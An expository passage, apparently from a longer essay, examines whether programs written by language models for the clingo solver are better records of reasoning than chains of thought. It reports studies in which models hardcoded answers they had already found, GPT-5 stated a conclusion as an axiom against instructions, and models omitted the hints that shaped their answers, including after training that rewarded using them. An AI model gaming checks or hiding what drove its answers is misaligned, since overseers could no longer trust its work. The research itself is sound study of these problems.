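If these facts replace the choice rule and the clues, clingo prints them without testing them. If the model adds them to an otherwise complete program, clingo still tests them against the clues, and a wrong arrangement leaves no answer set. But a reader could no longer tell from the number of answer sets whether the clues alone determine the solution, because the facts allow only one arrangement.

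Removing one clue at a time would reveal this, because with the three facts present, removing any or all of the clues does not change the answer. An explanation tool would also reveal it, since the tool would trace Yvette's price to a line that states it rather than to any clue.

A partly fixed program is harder to recognize. A model that has worked out the price of the ash item could write this:

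```
P=225 :- match(E,P,W), W="ash".
```

The rule has the same form as the one for clue 1, and it is true of the solution. If the model uses it in place of the rule for clue 2, the program still has exactly one answer set, the right one. To find the problem, a reader has to check which clue each rule translates. This rule doesn't translate any clue but follows from clues 2 and 3, and the program leaves out that step, which is part of the reasoning it is supposed to show.

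### Hiding the values from the model

Amonkar and colleagues tried three ways to stop models from solving the problem first. Warnings in the prompt reduced the share of solver-like text by about a quarter and didn't affect accuracy. GPT-OSS's hardcoded programs fell from 40 to 0 with one wording of the warning and to 1 with the other. But its partly fixed programs for the same problems rose from 11 to 15 with one wording and fell to 7 with the other. These programs still fixed the order of meeting friends to one the model had chosen in its chain of thought.

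Putting five problems into one prompt shortened every type of reasoning, not only the solving. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points overall and by 15 to 26 points on ZebraLogic.

The method that worked replaced the problem's values with placeholders. In a calendar problem, for example, the task became scheduling a meeting of length D1 for Person1 and Person2 on Day1, between T3 and T5, with Person2 busy from T3 to T2 and from T4 to T6. The placeholders were numbered randomly, so T3 could be earlier than T2. The program received a table of the real values only when it ran. Without the times, the model could not find a free slot itself, but it could still write a program to find one.

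With placeholders, solver-like text fell by 97%, from 2,820 tokens per problem to 78, and the share of chains of thought that contained any fell from 94% to 15%. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, which could be due to chance. The largest gain was for GPT-OSS on the problems about meeting friends, in Python, from 66% to 82%. It solved 28 of these problems that it had previously got wrong, and in 13 of them the earlier program had inherited its answer. Qwen's reasoning became 54% longer per problem. In the longest texts, the additional reasoning was about making the program handle values the model couldn't see.

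Withholding the values from the model saves tokens and also establishes, without anyone reading the chain of thought, that the solver found the answer. A model that has never seen the values cannot have copied an answer it already had into its program. However, the experiment covered only two models and the two datasets about meetings, not ZebraLogic.

ASP programmers often separate the facts of a particular problem from the general rules, as Hite and colleagues describe. For Sudoku, a model could therefore write the rules without seeing the grid, and software could add the grid's numbers afterwards.

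Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei (2026) did something like this on a larger scale in *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models*. Models had an hour to write general ASP rules for answering questions about images and short videos. The scene descriptions and questions were already encoded as facts. The models could try their rules on 100 examples with known answers. Clingo then ran the rules on 200 other examples that the models had never seen, so they could not have copied the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored between 92.7% and 100% on the three datasets. The study didn't examine the chains of thought, so it doesn't show whether the models did less solving on the examples they could see.

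Logic grid puzzles are less suited to this method, because most of the puzzle is in the clues. A model can solve "Against the Grain" just as well if Bonita is called Person1. Hiding the three prices would make the puzzle harder, because clues 2 and 3 depend on their order, but many puzzles have clues with no numbers. Showing the model the categories and only one clue at a time might work better, since a single clue rarely settles much. Someone would have to test whether either approach would reduce solver-like behaviour in ASP.

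### Stating the conclusion as a fact

A model can also distort a translation to get a result. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) looks for this in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer checks step by step. A Lean proof may use axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and the checker doesn't verify where they came from. The study counts a translation as gaming, whatever the model intended, if it is unfaithful and lets a proof succeed that a faithful translation would not have allowed.

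GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had to judge conclusions as true, false or uncertain in 303 problems, 203 of them from FOLIO. There were four conditions:

| Condition | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Baseline | translate and prove in one pass, with a free choice of answer |
| Directed | prove a given answer or report failure, once for "true" and once for "false" |
| Nudged | the same, with a hint that a literal translation may not be enough and no example of reporting failure |
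| Two-stage | first translate, then prove the result without changing the translation |

Gaming was rare in the single-pass conditions. In the baseline, 94% to 98% of the "true" and "false" answers were right, and the models often answered "uncertain". When told to prove a given answer, they reported failure in 40% to 76% of cases. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, examined 124 wrong answers from these conditions and judged the translation faithful in 95 of them. Unfaithful translations were more common with the hint (17 of 49) than without it (12 of 75). Only two translations stated the conclusion as an axiom.

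In the two-stage condition, however, GPT-5 added axioms to the fixed translation, against its instructions, in 107 cases over three runs of all 303 problems. Kim and colleagues analysed 105 of these cases and found that in 59 the model had simply added the conclusion as an axiom. It tended to do this after earlier attempts at a proof had failed. The set-up may have encouraged this, because the model could not go back and repair a gap it noticed in the translation. Comparing the two stages reveals every added axiom.

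DeepSeek-R1 changed the fixed translation only twice. Its errors were in the translation itself, where a comparison of the stages can't find them. One problem states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and asks whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A sound derivation needs a rule that connects the city with the Games. In ASP, it could look like this:

```
won_most_in("US","Tokyo").
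held_in("last Games","Tokyo").
won_most_at(C,G) :- won_most_in(C,L), held_in(G,L).
```

Stating the conclusion as a fact takes one line:

```
won_most_at("US","last Games").
```

GPT-5 translated the statement about Tokyo correctly, could not prove the conclusion, and added the equivalent of this line as an axiom. It still answered "uncertain", apparently because it recognized that the axiom was illegitimate. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the equivalent of the same line at the start, as its translation of the statement about Tokyo. It noted in its chain of thought that this reading would make the theorem trivial, then answered "true", which was correct. Claude Opus 4.5 did not notice the mistranslation.

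One model added the conclusion after failing to prove it and the other misread a premise, but both programs contain the same formal line. A reader who has only the finished program can see that the conclusion is assumed, but cannot tell which of these happened.

In another case, the program and answer even contradicted the chain of thought. DeepSeek-R1 turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores. It concluded "uncertain" in its chain of thought but answered "true", with a proof that Lean accepted. The right answer was "false".

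Kim and colleagues can't say how many mistranslations escaped detection. They checked 50 cases by hand and found six in which Claude Opus 4.5 had missed an error.

### What this means for ASP

Neither study used ASP, so the percentages may not apply to it. But ASP has the same weakness, because clingo accepts any fact in a program just as Lean accepts any axiom. For example, one can test whether Yvette's item is sandalwood by forbidding sandalwood for her and checking whether any answer set remains. If the program contains `match("Yvette",275,"sandalwood")` as a fact, none remains, and the test returns "yes" whatever the clues are.

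In a grid puzzle, a simple text search will at least find such a fact. Clues rarely give a complete match, so a `match` fact is a warning sign. The search won't find a conclusion written as a constraint, like the rule about the ash item.

A model may also take a different shortcut when writing a puzzle program. Adding a fact can help to prove a conclusion, but it can't repair a program that has no answer set because its constraints conflict. The shortcut there is to weaken a rule, as DeepSeek-V3.2 did in Sarkar's experiment.

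It is unknown how much of a puzzle models solve before they write ASP. Ishay and Lee state that models use their reasoning tokens to write and revise programs instead of searching for the answer. Their main evidence is that the models wrote more as the grids grew, but models that were searching for the answer could also write more on larger grids. In the study by Amonkar and colleagues, solver-like text on ZebraLogic also grew with puzzle size, from 532 tokens for the smallest third of puzzles to 4,148 for the largest.

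The 12 × 12 grids are better evidence because Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve them only with ASP. The model is very unlikely to have copied into its programs complete answers that it could not find by itself, so clingo must have done at least much of the search. On smaller puzzles, which the model can solve unaided, a correct program doesn't show whether clingo found the answer or the model had already found it and written it into the program.

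Reading the chain of thought helps, but it is also only text that the model produced, and it can leave out what influenced the program. Methods that examine a model's internal activity instead try to find which computations produced the text and the program. Kim and colleagues suggest that such methods might identify the mechanisms behind unfaithful translations, but it is unclear whether models small enough to study this way can translate well enough.

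## What does a program offer that a written chain of thought does not?

People who want to know how a model reached an answer usually read its chain of thought, and many researchers rely on it too. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought. In about 22% of them, a central claim depended on the text accurately describing what happens inside the model.

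A program that clingo runs is a better record of reasoning than a written chain of thought in some respects and a worse one in others. The two are hard to compare because researchers use the word "faithful" with a different meaning for each.

### Two meanings of "faithful"

A translation is faithful if the program's rules mean the same thing as the puzzle's text, while a chain of thought is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that these two kinds of faithfulness have to be checked against different things. Anyone can read the puzzle's text, but the process behind the model's answer is usually unknown.

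A record can be faithful to the model's reasoning but not to the puzzle, or the reverse. If a model misreads a clue and its chain of thought contains the misreading, the text may accurately show how the model reached a wrong answer. If a model solves the puzzle first and then translates every clue correctly into a program, the program is faithful to the puzzle but doesn't show how the model found the answer.

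*Making LLMs Reason?* (Beiser and Penz, 2025) defines a faithful chain of thought in two ways. It first requires the chain to correspond to how the model arrives at its answer, and elsewhere requires only that the result follow from the chain's steps. A program and its solver always meet the second definition, but they do not necessarily meet the first.

### What chains of thought leave out

Nobody can directly observe how a model reaches an answer, so researchers change the prompt or the written reasoning and see how the answer changes. Barez and colleagues describe an early experiment from 2023, in which Turpin and colleagues arranged the multiple-choice examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned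 the pattern and gave other reasons for the chosen answer.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered models' written chains of thought. They cut the text off partway and asked for the answer, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same whatever the text contains, the model can't have relied on the text much. On three of the eight tasks, the chain of thought changed the final answer less than 10% of the time. On algebra word problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time. Larger models relied on the text less on most tasks.

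*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested models trained specifically to reason. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, the study added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's opinion or an answer in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so greater length doesn't indicate greater openness about what influenced the answer.

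Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models and found that they mentioned the hint at rates between 39.7% and 89.9%. These rates also depend on how mentions are judged. Three methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases.

Young also cites a test closer to this subject, in which Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 a set of 445 logic puzzles. The model mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A reader of the chains of thought that left out the helpful hints would have concluded that the model had worked out the right answers without help.

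Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that such tests wrongly count texts as unfaithful when they are only incomplete. Any short text must omit most of what happens in a neural network, and one that omits the hint may still describe steps that mattered. In some of the models they examined, more than half of the texts labelled unfaithful were faithful by other measures. This is a fair objection to the word "unfaithful", but a reader who needs to know about the hint still won't learn about it from the text.

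Chains of thought can also mislead when nobody has planted a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", ten times each. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered "no" when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, and also when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river. It justified the first answer by comparing hemispheres and the second on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

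Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 points and the errors matched a general bias towards "yes" or "no". They counted 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Some of these cases may have another cause, because different wording can lead a model to recall different facts. But in a median of 18% of the flagged pairs, the model used the same facts and changed only the argument.

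Arcuschin and colleagues found a second problem in answers to hard mathematics questions. One question was for which n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single example for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The answer was right, but the text contains no such examination. The researchers conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for rejecting bad answers than for certifying good ones.

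### When the text is informative

A written chain of thought matters more when the model cannot solve the problem without it. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, had models track four letters in four boxes as the boxes swapped contents. The models wrote down the full arrangement after each swap. Xin then replaced one of these arrangements with a wrong one and let the model continue.

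The largest model in the main series, with 14 billion parameters, continued from the wrong arrangement 97% to 100% of the time, depending on the version. The smallest did so less than 20% of the time. No model corrected the change in more than 6% of cases. Even the capable models did no better than chance on four or more swaps when they didn't write the steps down.

This seems to contradict Lanham and colleagues' finding that larger models depend less on the text. But their models could often answer the questions without any text, whereas Xin's could not. A large logic grid puzzle is probably more like the boxes, since a model has to track many intermediate results. The model's answer would then depend heavily on the text, although the text could still omit a hint.

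Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether an explanation helps to predict what the model will do next. They had 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then predicted the answers for similar patients, with and without the explanation. If A is the share of correct predictions, the score is

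(A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without)

An increase from 80% to 86%, for example, would score 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The actual scores were between 11% and 37%, and using chains of thought instead of explanations written for a user led to the same conclusion. However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men and explained that it would not take active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were reversed.

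These results come from different models and tests, and no standard figure exists for the newest models. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

### The same mistake in both records

Suppose that a model solving "Against the Grain" reads clue 3 the wrong way round, so that Tabitha's item costs $50 more than the sandalwood one. Its chain of thought could look like this:

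1. Bonita's item costs $325, so Tabitha's and Yvette's cost $225 and $275 in some order.
2. Tabitha's item costs $50 more than the sandalwood one, so hers costs $275 and the sandalwood one costs $225.
3. The $225 item is Yvette's, so hers is sandalwood.
4. The $275 item is not Yvette's, so it must be ash.
5. That leaves poplar for Bonita. Her item costs more than Yvette's, as clue 2 requires.

The argument is sound apart from the misreading, and its last step confirms a clue. A simple misreading like this one is easier to find in English than in the program. A reader who compares each step with the clues will find the mistake in step 2. In the program's rule for clue 3, the same mistake is the plus sign in `P=Q+50`, and a reader can only tell that it is wrong by knowing that P is Tabitha's price and Q is the price of the sandalwood item.

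The program has the advantage when the mistake is in an inference. Suppose the model reads clue 3 correctly but then writes, "The sandalwood item costs more than Tabitha's, so it costs $325." This doesn't follow, because the sandalwood item could cost $275 and Tabitha's $225. To notice the mistake, a reader has to think of the case the model overlooked, and a long chain of thought may contain hundreds of inferences to check. A program that only translates the clues contains no such inferences, because clingo works out the consequences. If the model added its false conclusion to an otherwise correct program, there would be no answer set.

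A chain of thought can also contain a wrong step and still end with the right answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct length, 13, without comment. In the puzzle, the model could make the mistake in step 2 and still finish with the correct arrangement, even though anyone who followed the text would reach a different one. A program's answer can't differ from what its rules imply, because clingo uses the rules as written.

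### Is a program faithful by construction?

Lyu and colleagues built a method, Faithful CoT, on this difference. One of their examples of an ordinary chain of thought is for a problem about John, who has 13 Lego sets and sells some for $15 each to buy video games. He spends $160 and has $5 left, so he must have sold 11 sets and kept two. In the chain of thought, he instead sells all 13 and the total comes to $200. The final answer is that he has 0 sets left, although the number 0 appears nowhere in the reasoning before it.

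In Faithful CoT, the model writes a program with English comments, in Python or a logic language such as Datalog, a relative of ASP. Conventional software runs the program, and the program's output is the answer. Lyu and colleagues argue that this guarantees the program is a faithful explanation of the answer.

Barez and colleagues offer a way to test this argument. They require four things of a faithful explanation:

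- Each step matters, so that replacing it with its opposite would affect the conclusion.
- The conclusion depends on the steps given and not on some other, hidden reason.
- The explanation includes every important cause.
- The steps are valid reasoning.

The derivation of the answer from the program meets all four conditions. Replacing any clue's rule in "Against the Grain" with its opposite would exclude the present answer. This is true even of clue 1, although deleting its rule would not change the answer. Clingo's only information about the puzzle is the program, so there can be no hidden reason for the answer, and its inferences are valid unless the software has a bug.

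The translation from puzzle to program has no such guarantee, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that this stage is "still opaque". Their argument holds for the solver's work but doesn't explain why the model wrote the rules it did.

This gap matters less for a logic puzzle, because a reader can compare a rule with its clue without knowing how the model arrived at it. Suppose one of the hint experiments used a program, and the prompt for "Against the Grain" included a false remark that Yvette's item probably costs $225. A model that answers in text can adopt this price and invent a justification. But if clingo computes the answer and software reports it, the remark can affect the answer only by changing the program, so at least one rule must be wrong, missing or added. In a self-correction loop, the model might keep rewriting the program until clingo returned the price in the remark, but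 the final program would still contain such a fault. The program wouldn't mention the remark, but a careful comparison with the clues would expose the fault.

The guarantee doesn't cover correctness. *Logic-LM* (2023), which describes a similar method, promises faithful reasoning only "as long as the problem formulation is correct". Lyu and colleagues don't need this condition, since a wrong program still accurately shows how the wrong answer was reached. They hired people to judge programs that had led to right answers. The judges found at least 88% of the programs fully correct for most types of problem, but only 67% for yes-or-no general-knowledge questions. One program reached the right answer about Karachi and Alexander the Great using the false statement that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India.

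The guarantee also doesn't cover the comments, which the software ignores. In the mathematics problems, the comments list the steps that each step depends on. For 1.0% to 8.9% of the programs, depending on the dataset, this list was inconsistent or didn't match the code. But the comments did influence what the model wrote. When Lyu and colleagues removed them from the examples in the prompt, accuracy on questions about family relationships fell from 58.9% to 9.3%.

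### Comparing the two records

| Criterion | Chain of thought | Program with clingo |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer depend on the record? | to a degree that varies with the model and the task | yes, if software runs clingo and reports the result |
| Can a machine check the steps? | only after someone translates them into logic | yes |
| Can each part be tied to a clue? | often, but many steps combine clues with earlier results | yes, usually with one to three rules per clue |
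| How much is there to read? | more as the search gets longer | more as the number of clues grows |
| What must the reader know? | how to follow an argument | ASP, or how to test a program |
| What may be missing? | whatever influenced the model without appearing in the text | ambiguities, reasons for assumptions, doubts |

The difference in reading length between a program and a chain of thought is greatest for large puzzles. Amonkar and colleagues found that on ZebraLogic, the solving steps in a chain of thought take up much more text when the puzzle is large. Some of these steps lead nowhere, and a reader has to go through them in order because each may depend on earlier ones. Readers can take a program's rules in any order, and several people could divide them up.

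But a reader can learn why Yvette's item costs $275 from the argument in a good chain of thought, whereas with the program they would need an explanation tool.

The expertise required is an obstacle, even with a more familiar language than ASP. Lyu and colleagues hired judges with Python experience to check programs that calculate dates. When the judges marked a program as wrong, they were mistaken 41.7% of the time, for example because they wrongly thought the code misused a Python library. The sample was small, and the judges did not check ordinary chains of thought for comparison, so it is unclear how much better they would have done with English.

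Translating a puzzle into a program can also lose information. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists this as a weakness of solver-based methods and notes that it can make a problem unsolvable. A less serious example is clue 4 of "Against the Grain", that the $275 item is either the ash one or Yvette's. A chain of thought might include the sentence "I'll assume that both can't be true." The program has only `=1` after a pair of braces. The rule is more precise than the sentence, but it doesn't show that the clue had a second reading or that the choice of reading was uncertain.

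### What only the text can cover

Most questions people ask language models are not logic puzzles. Young remarks that Faithful CoT doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning, where no symbolic translation is feasible. Even when a question can be translated, the solver may not be able to check the hardest part. To decide whether an apple would sink in water, one of Lyu and colleagues' programs states that an apple has a density of 0.75 and water a density of 1, then compares the two numbers. The comparison is trivial, but the answer depends on whether the model remembered the densities correctly, which a solver can't check.

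A chain of thought may also reveal what a model was trying to do. In the earlier examples, only the chain of thought, not the finished program, showed that GPT-OSS had found the meeting time before writing a program to search for it, and that DeepSeek-R1 had noticed that its interpretation made a theorem trivial.

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad for work that requires memory or planning, rather than as a story about the model's reasoning. A scratchpad can be useful to someone monitoring the model even if it doesn't record every influence on the answer. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures monitorability separately from faithfulness, by whether a reader can detect from the text alone that something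 influenced the answer.

The experiments with hints show the limits of this approach. Young also reports that when Chen and colleagues trained models in a setting that rewarded using hints, the models used the hints more often but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Although a suspicious sentence in a chain of thought is good evidence of a problem, finding none is only weak evidence that the reasoning is sound.

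### The Jobs Puzzle and its unstated assumptions

The two records complement each other best when a puzzle relies on things that it doesn't state. The Jobs Puzzle is a well-known case. Roberta, Thelma, Steve and Pete hold eight different jobs between them, two each: chef, guard, nurse, telephone operator, police officer, teacher, actor and boxer. In shortened form, the clues are:

- The nurse is male.
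- The chef's husband is the telephone operator.
- Roberta is not a boxer.
- Pete has no education past the ninth grade.
- Roberta, the chef and the police officer went golfing together.

Most people would start by reasoning that the chef has a husband and is therefore a woman. She went golfing with Roberta, so she isn't Roberta and must be Thelma. A solver can't take even this first step unless the input states who is male and who is female. Ishay and colleagues therefore added to the version they gave GPT-3 that the chef is female and the operator male, that Roberta and Thelma are female and Steve and Pete male, and that the actor is male. They also stated that nurses, teachers and police officers need higher education and that the three golfers are different people.

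With all of these assumptions, the puzzle has one solution. Thelma is the chef and boxer, Roberta the guard and teacher, Steve the nurse and police officer, and Pete the telephone operator and actor. Dropping one assumption at a time shows how much each contributes:

| Assumption dropped | Solutions |
|---|---|
| none | 1 |
| The chef is a woman. | 3 |
| The actor is a man. | 5 |
| Nurses, teachers and police officers need higher education. | 6 |
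| The three golfers are different people. | 33 |

Some of these assumptions are safer than others. Hardly anyone would doubt that the golfers are three people. But many women now call themselves actors, and a male chef can have a husband. Dropping the assumption that the chef is a woman adds two solutions, in which Steve and Pete are married to each other. It also exposes another assumption, that nobody is their own husband. Without a rule for this, there would be a fourth solution, with Pete as both chef and telephone operator.

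A chain of thought is a good place to find a model's assumptions. In the sentence "The chef has a husband, so she is a woman", a reader can see both the assumption and the reason for it. But a model may use an assumption without writing it down, and a reader who shares it is unlikely to notice. If a program is missing an assumption, it usually has extra answer sets. Someone then has to write the assumption as a rule, and anyone who disagrees can delete that rule and see what changes.

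The rule itself doesn't show where it came from. This is how GPT-3 translated the assumption about the actor:

```
G="male" :- assign(P,J,G), J="actor".
```

The rule that the actor is male has the same form as the rule that the nurse is male, although only the nurse's sex is given in the puzzle and Ishay and colleagues added the actor's. Only the numbering in the comments distinguishes the two. Most of the added statements are numbered 10.1 to 10.6, but others are inside the original clues. The program would be clearer if every rule were labeled as a clue or an assumption and the comment for each assumption gave the reason for it.

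The comments still need checking against the rules. GPT-3 made its one mistake in this program in a rule that needed no knowledge of the world, only that two people can't have the same job. With some variables renamed, it wrote:

```
% 10.1 The same job cannot be assigned to
%      different people.
{P=Q}=0 :- assign(P,J,G), assign(Q,J,H),
           (P,G)!=(Q,H).
```

The comment is correct, but the rule requires P and Q to be different people whenever two facts assign the same job. It therefore permits exactly what it should forbid. In one answer set of this program, Roberta and Thelma are both guards and teachers, and nobody is the chef. The correct rule is shorter:

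```
P=Q :- assign(P,J,G), assign(Q,J,H).
```

A reader who saw only the comments would find a sensible account of the puzzle and miss the error in the program. The rules are enough to find the error, but without the comments the reader couldn't tell which of the other rules came from the puzzle and which from Ishay and colleagues.
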